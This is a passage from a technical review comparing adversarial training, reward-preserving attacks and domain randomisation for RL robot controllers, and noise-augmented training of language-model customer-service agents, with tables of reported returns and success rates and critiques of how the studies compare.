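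| Walker2d | SAC, value-based adversary | 5,866 ± 47 → 5,604 ± 24 | Holds | 337 ± 567 → 4,981 ± 1,567 |
| Ant | PPO, penalty | 5,628 ± 440 → 5,543 ± 89 | Holds | −404 ± 139 → 3,196 ± 83 |
| Ant | PPO, learned adversary | 5,628 ± 440 → 5,433 ± 97 | Holds | −404 ± 139 → 2,408 ± 98 |
| Ant | SAC, value-based adversary | 6,583 ± 1,852 → 6,719 ± 66 | Holds | −1,953 ± 1,213 → 2,757 ± 1,297 |

Nakanishi and colleagues trained each kind of agent with eight seeds, picked the median agent and tested it in 20 episodes. The ± figures are standard deviations across those episodes, so they don't measure variation between training runs. Agents with a learned adversary used twice as many interaction steps as the clean-trained ones, because half the steps went to the adversary. Except on Walker2d, the agents with a learned or value-based adversary also had the sensitivity penalty.

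Clean return rose only for PPO agents on Hopper and Walker2d. The clean-trained agents' scores there varied by 800 to 900 points between episodes, so they had obvious room to improve. On Walker2d, the penalty reduced that variation to 6 points. But SAC with clean training scored 5,866 on the same robot, well above any of the PPO agents. Adversarial training apparently made up for part of a weakness in PPO training, but switching to SAC helped more.

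Adversarial training lowered scores most where clean training had worked best. On HalfCheetah, the clean-trained SAC agent scored almost twice as much as the PPO agent, and adversarial training reduced its score to the PPO agent's level. A likely explanation is that the fastest gait depends on precise sensor readings, so an agent with unreliable readings has to run more cautiously.

Adversarial training would rarely benefit the SAC agent on HalfCheetah. It scores 5,104 points less than the clean-trained agent in clean conditions and 3,635 more under the worst attack, so its average is higher only if such attacks affect more than 58 per cent of the deployment. For the PPO agent with the penalty, the threshold is 9 per cent. The clean-trained SAC agent also scored higher against random noise of the same size, with 6,411 points to 5,798, so a developer who expects ordinary sensor noise on HalfCheetah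 would get better results from clean training.

On Ant, the same method did not visibly lower the score in clean conditions. Random noise alone cut the clean-trained SAC agent's score from 6,583 to 996, while the adversarially trained agent scored 6,552. Ant has 111 sensor readings and HalfCheetah has 17, which may be one reason small errors do more damage on Ant, but the robots differ in many other ways.

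Adversarial training could add almost nothing on Hopper, because the clean-trained SAC agent scored 2,979 even under the worst attack. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that the varied behaviour rewarded by maximum-entropy training already protects SAC agents on Hopper and Walker2d. This explanation fits Hopper better than Walker2d, where a learned attack cut the clean-trained SAC agent's score from 5,866 to 337.

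Nakanishi and colleagues also trained SAC in the full alternating loop, against a separate adversary trained with PPO. On Walker2d, the agent's clean return was 3,493, which was 40 per cent lower than with clean training, even though the adversary had 5 million extra training steps. Adding the sensitivity penalty raised the clean return to 5,182 but lowered the worst return under attack from 1,343 to 821.

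### How much of the experience to attack

Nakanishi and colleagues varied how often their value-based adversary interfered while the agent gathered experience. Even when the adversary never interfered, the agent's value estimates and policy updates still accounted for it. The Ant agents were also trained with the sensitivity penalty, but the HalfCheetah agents in this comparison were not.

| Share of experience under attack | HalfCheetah, clean | HalfCheetah, worst attack | Ant, clean | Ant, worst attack |
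|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean training | 10,985 ± 117 | −51 ± 267 | 6,583 ± 1,852 | −1,953 ± 1,213 |
| None | 9,083 ± 80 | 1,290 ± 103 | 6,062 ± 1,450 | 40 ± 108 |
| Half | 7,782 ± 99 | 2,660 ± 197 | 6,719 ± 66 | 2,757 ± 1,297 |
| All | 6,100 ± 76 | 3,329 ± 88 | 6,069 ± 408 | 2,908 ± 1,374 |

On HalfCheetah, attacking a larger share of the training experience lowered clean return and increased robustness at each step. Raising the share from none to half lowered clean return by 1,301 points and raised return under attack by 1,370. The tradeoff was much worse from half to all, where clean return fell by another 1,682 points and return under attack rose by only 669.

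The Ant agents did not face the same trade-off, because attacking half of the experience gave the highest clean return and most of the robustness. When the adversary attacked all of the experience from the start, three of the eight training runs became stuck with poor policies, compared with the usual two. Nakanishi and colleagues think this happened because the strong attacks came before the agent had learned to behave sensibly.

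They therefore tried starting at a temperature of 1,000, where the adversary chooses readings almost at random, and gradually lowering it to 4. All eight runs then trained stably. The median agent scored 6,420 in clean conditions and 3,022 under the worst attack, compared with 6,069 and 2,908 with a full-strength adversary throughout. Some of the loss in clean performance on Ant was therefore due to failed learning, which starting with a weaker adversary can prevent. On HalfCheetah, the steady decline looks more like a trade-off between running fast and tolerating false readings.

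### Reward-preserving attacks

A fixed limit on the size of an attack applies equally throughout the task. Schott and colleagues argue that this makes training either too harsh or too mild. On open ground, a robot can recover from large errors in its sensor readings, but on a narrow bridge the same errors would make it fall no matter what it had learned. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, the robot gets no reward to learn from.

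Their reward-preserving attacks limit the damage instead of the size. Let Q_clean(s, a) be the best return an agent can get after action a in state s without attacks, and Q_worst(s, a) the best it can get against the strongest permitted attacks. An attack preserves a share α of the reward if, for every state and action, a policy adapted to that attack could still achieve

Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α[Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a)].

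If the best clean return is 100 and the best return under the strongest attack is 20, then under any attack allowed at α = 0.6, a policy can still achieve a return of at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. The adversary may use its full strength at α = 0 and cannot lower the best achievable return at α = 1.

The value of α also determines when the agent should give up a high-reward route for a safer one. If the attack takes as much reward as it is allowed to, the agent should switch when its worst-case return improves by more than α/(1 − α) times the clean return it loses, or 1.5 times at α = 0.6.

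In the cliff example, the safe route scores 4 points less than the short route in clean conditions. If the strongest attack raises the slip probability to 0.2, the safe route improves the worst case by 12.7 points, which is more than 1.5 × 4 = 6, so the agent should take it. If the strongest attack raises the probability only to 0.05, the improvement is 1.3 points, which is less than 6, so the agent should take the short route. A planner that considered only the worst case would take the safe route both times.

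#### Setting the strength in each state

Computing the best policy for every possible attack is impractical in a large task, so Schott and colleagues approximate that policy with a slowly updated copy of the agent. They also separate the direction of an attack from its strength. They find the direction using the agent's critic, the network that estimates how good an action is, by calculating which small change in the observation would lead the agent to the action with the lowest estimated value.

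To set the strength, they train another network to predict the return after an attack of strength η in the current state. Suppose it predicts a return of 800 without attacks and 200 under constant attacks at the maximum strength of 0.3. With α = 0.6, the predicted return after the attack must be at least 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 800 = 560. The program tries 40 strengths, starting at 0.3 and multiplying by 0.75 each time. If the predicted returns are 430 at a strength of 0.3, 520 at 0.225 and 590 at 0.169, it selects 0.169. On the narrow bridge, where even a weak attack would be disastrous, it would select a much lower strength.

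The program then draws a random attack strength from an exponential distribution, set so that 99 per cent of draws fall below the selected value. The average draw is about 22 per cent of that value, so most attacks are far weaker than the rule permits. Occasional attacks can exceed the usual maximum, up to 0.5. Schott and colleagues found that these rare, very strong attacks improved training.

#### Results on HalfCheetah

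Schott and colleagues tested the method only on HalfCheetah and only with attacks on observations. They took an SAC agent already trained for 20 million clean steps and trained it for another 30 million under attack. They used three seeds for each setting and tested the agents at attack strengths from 0 to 0.2.

Agents trained at one fixed attack strength did best when tested at that strength, and did poorly against much weaker or much stronger attacks. Clean deployment is an attack of strength zero, so this specialisation also affects clean return. The agents may have learned to correct for errors of a particular size. For example, an agent whose tilt reading is always wrong by 0.1 in the most harmful direction may learn to lean the other way by a similar amount, and it would then lean wrongly when the reading is accurate. In Schott and colleagues' fixed-strength training, every attack was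 applied at full strength, so the agents never saw an accurate observation after the clean phase.

Agents trained with attack strengths drawn uniformly at random, up to a maximum, coped with a wider range of attacks. In the main comparison, the adaptive method with α = 0.6 did better still at every strength above zero and kept more clean return than the other adversarially trained agents. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 all worked well. In further tests with other ways of choosing the direction, agents specialised in one strength sometimes did slightly better at that strength, but the adaptive agent outperformed them in clean conditions or under stronger attacks.

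These results support using varied and mostly mild attacks, but they do not isolate the benefit of adapting to the state. Even when the adaptive method selects the maximum strength of 0.3, its attacks average about 0.065, whereas uniform random draws up to 0.3 average 0.15. The adaptive agents may have kept more clean return simply because they trained under conditions closer to clean. Drawing strengths in every state from one fixed exponential distribution with the same average as the adaptive method would separate the two explanations.

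The comparison also doesn't measure the full loss in clean performance from adversarial training. Measuring it would require another agent that spent the extra 30 million steps in clean training. The ranking of the methods is less certain than the amount of training might suggest, because the experiment used only three seeds and one task.

### Why the results differ between papers

Studies disagree about how much adversarial training lowers clean return, partly because they use attacks of different strengths, but their reported limits on attack strength are hard to compare. Schott and colleagues limit the total length of the change to the observation, while Nakanishi and colleagues limit the change to each reading. HalfCheetah has 17 readings, so changing each by 0.15 gives a total length of 0.15 × √17 = 0.62. That is about three times the largest strength Schott and colleagues tested, if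 the readings have the same scale. An agent might keep its clean return after training against the weaker attacks but lose some of it after training against the stronger ones.

The agent's starting point also matters. An agent pre-trained for 20 million clean steps can already run, so attacks are less likely to stop it from learning. Nakanishi and colleagues trained their agents from scratch. Pre-training is similar to the gradual start that helped on Ant, but it also gives the agent a lot of clean experience, which may preserve clean return whatever the attacks do.

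Experimenters also choose which agents to report. Nakanishi and colleagues tried their methods with and without the sensitivity penalty and kept the more robust version for the main comparison, which is reasonable for a paper about robustness. Without the penalty, one of their SAC methods scored 7,313 on HalfCheetah in clean conditions and 2,416 under the worst attack. With the penalty, it scored 6,027 and 4,647. A developer who expects few attacks might prefer the version without the penalty, which scored 1,286 points higher in clean conditions.

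An agent's score under attack depends on how hard the experimenters looked for weaknesses. Andam and colleagues tested each of their agents against 2,328 learned attackers, whereas earlier papers typically used 30 to 200. They trained one kind of attacker with 432 settings and picked the strongest 5 per cent against each of six training methods. These six sets overlapped little, so an attacker tuned against one agent may be harmless to another. A paper that reuses a few attackers can therefore overstate how robust its agents are. Measuring clean returns requires no attacker, so they do not have this problem.

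Andam and colleagues trained all their agents with PPO for 2 million steps on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, using three seeds. Their own method, Advis, performed best in all three tasks under the worst attack. Advis estimates the effect of attacks from clean episodes by weighting each episode according to how likely its recorded actions would have been under a worst-case attack. If an attack lowers an action's probability from 0.4 to 0.3, that step multiplies the episode's weight by 0.75. Ten such steps reduce the weight to 0.06, so Andam and colleagues use shorter stretches of episodes to keep the estimates from becoming too erratic.

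Advis scored 4,111, 1,569 and 2,155 under the worst attack in the three tasks, but its clean return on Hopper was 2,600, the lowest of the six methods. The other five ranged from 3,106 to 3,555. WocaR-RL, an earlier method that trains an extra network to estimate the worst case, had the highest clean returns on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and the lowest attacked returns in all three tasks. This suggests a trade-off between clean and attacked returns, though Andam and colleagues' comparison has no clean-trained agent against which to measure any loss in clean return.

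Two papers also reported very different results for WocaR-RL on Walker2d, despite using the same limit on the attacks and the same number of training steps. Nakanishi and colleagues reported a clean return of 4,579 and a worst attacked return of 3,791, while Andam and colleagues reported 6,403 and 185. The larger search for attackers may explain much of the gap under attack, but not the difference of 1,824 in clean return. The two groups used different programs, and Andam and colleagues used a newer version of the simulated robot.

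An error in shared code may have made adversarial training look less harmful to performance in clean conditions than it is. Andam and colleagues found a mistake in the original program for the sensitivity penalty, which was also present in later programs based on it. To find the most harmful reading, the program starts from the true one and moves step by step towards readings that change the agent's behaviour more. At the true reading the change in behaviour is zero, its minimum, so the slope gives no direction and the search needs a random push to start. The mistake made this push far too small early in training, when the permitted attacks were also small. Agents trained with this code may therefore have faced less adversarial pressure than intended.

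Even with correct code and thorough attacks, the result can depend on which task is tested. Adversarial training severely reduces SAC's clean performance on HalfCheetah but not on Ant. Nearly all of these tests also use small changes to sensor readings, so they do not show how the agents would perform under a natural shift, such as a heavier body, or on a physical robot.

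## Robots trained in randomised simulators

Experiments on physical robots test agents in a third environment, which differs from both the clean, unrandomised simulator and the randomised one. Even a carefully calibrated simulator gets some of the friction, motor behaviour or delays wrong, so an agent trained without randomisation also meets new conditions on the robot. An agent trained with randomisation may do better on the robot because it copes with the simulator's errors, and still do worse than the other agent in the unrandomised simulator.

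Trials on hardware are also slow and few. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested each policy in 10 trials on a robot hand at OpenAI. The hand often broke, and repairs changed parts of the system. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reran one of those policies after changes to the hand and its simulator, and the policy's average score fell from 18.8 to 4.0. Scores from different periods are therefore hard to compare, even for the same policy.

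### Drawing the parameters

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target. Their simulator randomised 95 parameters. The table compares some of the ranges with those for the robot hand.

| Parameter | Pushing arm, 2017 | Robot hand, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of each robot part | 0.25 to 4 times the default | 0.5 to 1.5 times the default |
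| Joint damping | 0.2 to 20 times the default | 0.3 to 3 times the default |
| Strength of motor response | 0.5 to 2 times the default | 0.75 to 1.5 times the default |
| Friction | 0.1 to 5 (puck) | 0.7 to 1.3 times the default |
| Object | Mass of 0.1 to 0.4 kg | 0.95 to 1.05 times the default size |

Most of these values stayed fixed within an episode. For the arm, the simulator drew masses on a logarithmic scale, so a part's mass was as likely to be 0.25 to 1 times its normal value as 1 to 4 times.

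Other disturbances changed at every step. The arm's simulator added sensor noise with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of each reading's usual variation. It also added a random delay to the 40 milliseconds between actions. The delay averaged between 1 and 8 milliseconds, depending on the episode. The hand's simulator included effects missing from its physics engine, such as slack in the motors, late actions and tracking markers that briefly froze. So what roboticists call randomisation often combines domain randomisation with random noise.

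### Widening the ranges automatically

The agent may learn nothing if the ranges are too wide, but narrow ranges may not include the real robot's values. Akkaya and colleagues' method, automatic domain randomisation, adjusts the width of the ranges based on the agent's progress. Training starts in a single simulator calibrated to the robot, so each parameter's lower and upper limits start out equal. The program then repeats three steps.

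1. It picks one limit of one parameter at random, sets the parameter to that value, and draws all the others from their current ranges.
2. It runs the agent and records how many targets the agent reaches.
3. Once it has enough runs at that limit, it averages them. If the average is above a high threshold, it moves the limit outwards by a fixed amount. If the average is below a low threshold, it moves the limit inwards.

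For instance, if the friction range is 0.9 to 1.1 and the agent does well at 1.1, the upper limit might move to 1.12. The agent also trains throughout on ordinary draws from the ranges.

Akkaya and colleagues summarise the width of the ranges for d parameters as

(1/d) Σ ln(upper limit − lower limit).

An increase of 0.69 in this measure means the typical range has doubled. During one training run, the measure rose from −0.88 to 0.13, so the typical range became about 2.7 times as wide.

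In simulation, agents trained on gradually widening randomisation ranges learned faster than agents that faced fixed ranges from the start, and wider fixed ranges slowed learning more. Gradual widening therefore reduces the difficulty of randomising many parameters at once, which Josifovski and colleagues warned about.

### What happened without randomisation

Peng and colleagues tested the arm with different amounts of randomisation, using policies with and without memory. One policy without memory received the last eight states and actions as extra inputs.

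| Policy | Randomisation in training | Success on the robot | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | All parameters | 89% | 28 |
| With memory | All except the masses of the arm's parts | 64% | 22 |
| With memory | All except puck friction | 48% | 27 |
| With memory | All except time between actions | 29% | 17 |
| With memory | All except sensor noise | 25% | 12 |
| No memory, recent history as input | All parameters | 70% | 20 |
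| No memory | All parameters | 67% | 12 |
| No memory | None | 0% | 10 |

The last two rows give the most direct comparison. If randomisation made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 8 successes in 12 trials against none in 10 would occur about once in 600 experiments. Peng and colleagues' margins of error are what the number of trials alone would give, so they leave out variation between training runs. The gap between 25 and 29 per cent is too small to interpret at these sample sizes, but the fall from 89 per cent to below 30 is large.

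The unrandomised policy succeeded in 51 per cent of trials in randomised simulators but in none on the robot, so the robot was much harder for it than a typical randomised simulator. Peng and colleagues had done little calibration, and the real and simulated arms moved quite differently when given the same commands. Their experiment is strong evidence that randomisation can make up for a poor simulator. It doesn't show whether a better simulator would have worked as well without randomisation, or how much performance the randomised policies lost in the unrandomised simulator.

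The robot hand had a better-calibrated simulator and a harder task, turning a block to one target orientation after another. Each trial ended when the hand had reached 50 targets, dropped the block or spent more than 80 seconds on one target. Andrychowicz and colleagues removed one group of randomisations at a time and counted the targets reached in 10 trials per policy.

| Randomisation in training | Mean | Median |
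|---|---|---|
| All | 18.8 | 13 |
| All except sensor noise | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| All except physical parameters | 3.5 | 2 |
| All except effects missing from the physics engine | 3.5 | 2 |
| None | 1.1 | 0 |

The trials of the five policies were interleaved, so gradual wear of the hand cannot explain the differences. However, each row represents only one trained policy, and the best policy's individual trials ranged from 1 target to 50. The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance.

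Training with sensor noise mattered more when the hand located the block with cameras instead of a precise tracking system. Without that noise, the median fell from 11.5 to 3.5. This fits the idea that a perturbation helps when it resembles an error the robot will encounter.

Randomisation greatly increased the amount of training needed. Without it, the agent learned to turn the block in simulation after about 3 years of simulated experience. To perform equally well in the fully randomised simulator, it needed about 100 years. A comparison after 3 years would have tested the randomised agent long before it had finished learning.

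Randomising the appearance of the simulated images had an even clearer effect. For the later Rubik's cube task, Akkaya and colleagues trained a network to estimate the cube's orientation from camera images. Without randomisation, its average error was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones, about the same as random guessing (about 126 degrees). With randomisation, the average error was 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

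### Whether wider ranges help

In the same work, Akkaya and colleagues compared automatic widening with the ranges the 2018 team chose by hand. Both agents practised turning the block for nearly 14 days with the same network and settings. The typical range in the automatic run ended up at least 1.6 times as wide as the hand-chosen one.

In a simulator with the hand-chosen ranges, the agent trained on those ranges reached an average of 42.5 targets, and the agent with wider training reached 40.5. On the physical hand, they reached 2.7 and 13.3 respectively, so their ranking in simulation was a poor guide to their ranking on the robot.

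The two agents differed in more than the width of their randomisation ranges. The hand-chosen ranges suited the earlier hardware, and nobody had retuned them after it changed. The automatic agent also had the benefit of starting with easier conditions. Because both agents trained with randomisation, the comparison does not show whether an agent trained without it could have succeeded in the recalibrated simulator.

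An agent trained for longer, with more computing power and even wider ranges, averaged 32 targets on the hand. On the Rubik's cube, agents trained for two weeks averaged 1.8 moves with hand-chosen ranges and 3.8 with automatic ones. The best agent later completed a full sequence of 43 moves in 2 of 10 trials. Some of this improvement may come from the extra months of training rather than the wider ranges.

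### A quadruped that transferred without randomisation

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), Xie, Da and colleagues trained policies for the Laikago, a four-legged robot on which earlier researchers had reported that direct transfer failed. Policies trained without randomisation could walk, trot and pace on the physical robot. The team also tested one trotting and one pacing policy on the robot under added disturbances, and counted a test as passed if the robot kept its balance for more than 10 seconds. The trotting policy passed with an extra 10 kg and the pacing policy with an extra 8 kg, and both passed with an added delay of 16 milliseconds.

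Direct transfer appears to have worked here because of two design choices. The policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, and the motors pulled only weakly towards their target joint angles, so the legs could give way when a foot touched the ground unexpectedly. The pacing robot often fell sideways without the velocity estimate, and the trotting robot became sensitive to the exact moment of contact when its motors were four times as stiff. Both of these versions failed on the physical robot, even with randomisation added to their training.

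In simulation, randomisation often made these altered policies less robust. Xie and colleagues randomised mass, inertia, motor stiffness and delay together and trained three policies per condition. For pacing without the velocity estimate, randomisation raised the average delay a policy could tolerate from 12 to 38 milliseconds. But it reduced the extra mass the policy could carry from 18 to 9 kg, even though mass had been randomised, and the sideways push it could withstand from 22 to 13 newtons.

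They also trained the successful trotting design with randomisation. Its top speed fell by 18 per cent, from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, both in the clean simulator and on the robot. Randomisation itself may not explain the whole loss. Every policy had the same maximum number of training steps, and the hand had needed more than 30 times as much experience with randomisation as without it. The quadruped's policies also had no memory, so they could not use past steps to infer which version of the robot they were controlling.

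Xie and colleagues recommend randomising only the parameters where the simulator's error is large enough to make the policy fail. For example, their policies trained without randomisation failed at delays above 17 milliseconds, while one trained with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds worked at 32, both in simulation and on their robot, a Laikago. Its real delay was under 4 milliseconds, so it did not need this protection, but they note that another four-legged robot with longer delays did. A developer following their advice would use simulation to find which errors make a policy fail, estimate whether the real robot has errors that large, and randomise only the parameters for which it does.

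The arm's results fit this account, since its performance suffered most when the time between actions was fixed or sensor noise was removed. Xie and colleagues expect a larger mismatch between simulation and reality for running or jumping than for the gaits they tested. Staying upright for 10 seconds is also a lower standard than turning a block 50 times without dropping it. Their result therefore shows that randomisation is unnecessary for some robots, but it does not suggest that the hand could have succeeded without it.

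### Memory and the sim-to-real bound

An agent trained in a randomised simulator may become over-cautious if it cannot tell which environment it is in. Suppose a robot takes 100 steps on a floor that is firm in half the training episodes and slippery in the other half, and no single sensor reading shows which. A fast gait earns a reward of 3 per step on a firm floor and nothing on a slippery one, while a careful gait earns 2 per step on either.

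An agent without memory would average 1.5 per step with the fast gait, so it always walks carefully. On a firm floor, it earns 200 when it could earn 300. An agent with memory can try the fast gait for one step, then choose its gait based on whether its foot slipped. It earns 300 on the firm floor and 198 on the slippery one.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, use this kind of adaptation to bound the sim-to-real gap, which they define as the best possible return on the real robot minus the randomised agent's return there. In the simplest version, the simulator has M possible settings, each equally likely in training, and one of them matches the robot exactly. Training finds the policy with memory that has the highest average return over all M settings.

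Suppose that some other policy loses at most C in every setting, compared with the best policy for that setting. The randomised agent has the highest average return, so its average loss is also at most C, and its losses over all M settings add up to at most MC. No loss can be negative, so the loss in the setting that matches the robot is at most MC.

It remains to find a policy that loses little in every setting. Chen and colleagues construct one that experiments to learn about its environment while still collecting reward. This gives a sim-to-real gap of at most a constant times

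D√[M³H ln(MH)],

where H is the number of steps in the task. D is a limit on how many steps the agent needs, on average, to get from any state to any other if it tries to. Apart from the logarithm, a task 100 times as long has a bound only 10 times as large, so the bound on the loss per step falls to a tenth. If every two settings differ clearly in the effects of at least one action, the agent can identify its environment outright, and the bound grows only with the cube of ln H. Without that condition, no policy can guarantee a gap smaller than the order of √(DMH).

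The limit D rules out mistakes the agent cannot undo. If a slip in the example above ended the episode, an agent that tried the fast gait first would earn 300 on a firm floor and nothing on a slippery one, an average of 150. The careful gait averages 200, so even an agent with memory would choose it. Chen and colleagues prove that without a limit like D, the gap can grow in proportion to the length of the task. The hand's task has no such limit, because a dropped block ends the trial.

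For parameters drawn from continuous ranges, such as friction, no draw matches the robot exactly. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that small changes in the simulator around the robot's true setting cause only small changes in return, and they divide the main part of the bound by the probability that a random draw lands near that setting. If a developer doubles the ranges of ten independent parameters, this probability falls by a factor of about 1,000, and the bound grows accordingly. This is a reason to avoid needlessly wide ranges, but an upper limit on the loss is a poor prediction of the actual loss, and the robot hand's best agent was trained with the widest ranges.

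The bound also assumes that the real robot matches one of the randomised simulators. The hand's simulator applied force directly at the joints, but tendons move the real fingers, so no choice of parameters would have made the simulator exact. The theory explains how an agent trained in randomised simulators can avoid an averaged policy, but it doesn't guarantee the results on the arm or the hand.

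Experiments support the explanation. The arm's policy succeeded in 89 per cent of trials with memory and 67 per cent without, but the second figure comes from 12 trials, so the size of the gap is quite uncertain. The robot hand's policy reached a median of 13 targets with memory and 3.5 without, but Andrychowicz and colleagues measured these at different times, which makes the comparison less reliable.

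Their simulator results are better evidence. Without randomisation, policies with and without memory learned equally fast and performed equally well. With randomisation, the policy with memory did better, as expected if memory helps by identifying the environment. After that policy had handled a block for 5 seconds, the contents of its memory could be used to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average, and the prediction was right in 80 per cent of cases.

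### Adversarial training on a physical robot

Randomisation can prepare an agent for errors the real robot has, whereas the attacks used in adversarial training may never occur in ordinary use. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of adversarial training on a wheeled robot that follows a person. The robot's networks learned from labelled examples, not by reinforcement learning.

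One network detected hand gestures that switch the robot on and off. During adversarial training, an attack could change each colour value in an image by up to 1 or 2 steps out of 256, too little for a person to notice. The researchers then ran the robot without attacks in seven scenarios, including strong sunlight and an operator in a surgical mask, and counted the misread gestures that switched it on or off.

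| Attack limit in training | Accuracy on clean images | Errors on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 71.9% | 18 |

The robot made no extra errors when accuracy on clean images fell by nearly 6 points, but a larger loss made it unreliable. Accuracy on stored images was therefore only a rough guide to the robot's behaviour.

A second network turned laser distance readings into driving commands. Lechner and colleagues trained it never to drive forward if the readings showed something within 20 cm, and checked this for every combination of readings the rule covered. They tried three versions of the rule, each covering more combinations than the last. A network trained without the rule completed all seven driving scenarios, while those trained with it completed five, four and none. But specially constructed readings could make the network without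 the rule drive forward even when they showed a large object 10 cm ahead. The rule prevented this in the other networks.

With seven scenarios, chance could explain a fall from seven successes to five, but not a fall to zero. The network with the strictest rule fitted only 57 per cent of its own training examples, so it had failed to learn the task. The other two fitted over 97 per cent and failed only when driving forward, in situations close to those the rule covered, so they seem to have driven too cautiously where the rule did not apply.

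Larger networks and better training methods might have reduced these losses. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) tested five such improvements on driving, robot navigation and gesture recognition, using 456 models. In the driving task, each model steered a simulated car through 400 runs. After strong adversarial training, a network with 7.7 million adjustable values crashed less than the standard one, which had 440,000. So did a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. But no model trained under the strongest attacks drove safely, even though the test runs contained no attacks.

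Across the three tasks, the improvements raised accuracy and robustness by single digits, while adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by about ten times as much. Combining several improvements worked best. In these experiments, ordinary training was still the better choice for a robot that is rarely attacked.

An adversary can be more useful if its disturbances test something the task requires. In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019), a person disturbed a robot's grasps during training, which taught the robot to reject unstable ones. It then grasped objects significantly more often than a robot trained alone. A grasp that survives a person's interference is likely to be firmer in ordinary use too, whereas resistance to tiny changes in colour did not help the wheeled robot read its operator's gestures.

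## Language-model agents trained with faulty tools and unclear users

Language-model agents that serve customers must deal with people who leave out details or change their minds, and with software that times out or returns incomplete records. Developers usually train these agents with clear requests and working software. When researchers added faults to the training, the effect on performance in clean conditions ranged from a slight gain to the loss of almost everything the agent would have learned without them.

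### How a tool-using agent practises

At each turn, the language model reads the conversation so far and either writes to the user or calls a tool, such as a function that looks up an order. The tool's result is then added to the conversation. If a customer wants to return a keyboard, the agent might ask for a name, look up the order, confirm the item and call the function that records the return.

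Training takes thousands of such conversations, so a second language model usually plays the user, following written instructions about what the user wants and how they behave. When a conversation ends, a program or another model checks whether the agent completed the task and assigns the reward.

A common training method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an advantage, which compares its reward r with the rest of the group:

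A = (r − μ)/σ.

Here μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. The update makes the agent more likely to repeat what it wrote in attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat what it wrote in attempts with a negative one. If two of eight attempts succeed, and success earns 1 and failure 0, the successes get an advantage of 1.73 and the failures −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the agent learns nothing from the task.

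### Mixing clean and noisy attempts

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds perturbations to this procedure in a method called NoisyAgent. To create user noise, a language model rewrites the simulated user's instructions before the conversation starts, so that the user is vague, changes their requirements halfway through, or adds irrelevant information. The user's goal stays the same, so the task remains solvable.

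During the conversation, the program adds tool noise by replacing some tool results with an error message, a truncated result, incorrect information, or a result padded with unnecessary detail. These faults are random and not designed to manipulate the agent.

For each task, the agent makes some attempts in a clean environment and at most half in a noisy one. NoisyAgent computes advantages separately for the clean and noisy attempts. Suppose four of eight clean attempts succeed and one of eight noisy attempts does. In a single pooled group, every success would get an advantage of 1.48 and every failure −0.67. The advantages would sum to +3.2 for the clean attempts and −3.2 for the noisy ones, so the update would favour whatever the agent did in clean conversations, even where the noise alone caused the difference. With separate groups, each sum is zero, and the one success under noise gets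 an advantage of 2.65 instead of 1.48, so the agent learns more from it.

Training starts without any noise. The program then tracks the gap

Δ = success rate in clean attempts − success rate in noisy attempts.

When Δ falls below 0.05, the program increases both the share of noisy attempts and the severity of the noise. An agent that completes 40 per cent of clean attempts moves on to harder noise if it completes 37 per cent of noisy ones, but not if it completes 30 per cent. The rule is weak on very hard tasks, where an agent can have a small gap even though it has not adapted to the noise. For example, an agent that completes 2 per cent of clean attempts and 1 per cent of noisy ones also moves on.

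### Clean and noisy scores

Chen and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with about 8 and 32 billion parameters. They tested the agents on two sets of simulated customer-service tasks. τ²-Bench covers retail, airline and telecoms tasks, and VitaBench covers food delivery, in-store services and travel. For the noisy tests, they used AgentNoiseBench, which adds user and tool noise to the same kinds of task.

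The table gives the percentage of attempts each agent completed. The clean-trained agents used GSPO, the GRPO variant that NoisyAgent builds on, with the same settings but no noise.

| Model | Tasks | Clean test, clean-trained | Clean test, NoisyAgent | Noisy test, clean-trained | Noisy test, NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Retail | 46.5 | 47.6 | 31.8 | 36.4 |
| 8B | Airline | 37.5 | 40.0 | 32.5 | 38.0 |
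| 8B | Telecoms | 39.0 | 40.8 | 34.4 | 38.4 |
| 8B | Delivery | 21.3 | 22.3 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| 8B | In-store | 23.0 | 24.0 | 15.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B | Travel | 4.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 32B | Retail | 58.6 | 60.3 | 37.7 | 43.2 |
| 32B | Airline | 46.5 | 49.5 | 39.0 | 46.0 |
| 32B | Telecoms | 43.9 | 45.4 | 39.3 | 43.4 |
| 32B | Delivery | 27.3 | 29.0 | 23.8 | 28.8 |
| 32B | In-store | 30.5 | 32.3 | 17.5 | 22.0 |
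| 32B | Travel | 9.0 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 9.5 |

NoisyAgent scored higher in all twelve clean comparisons, but by small margins. Chen and colleagues don't report error bars or the number of tasks. The scores are consistent with 114 tasks each in retail and telecoms, 50 in airline and 100 in each of the other areas, with four attempts per task. If those counts are right, the 8B model's one-point gain in delivery means 89 successes in 400 attempts instead of 85.

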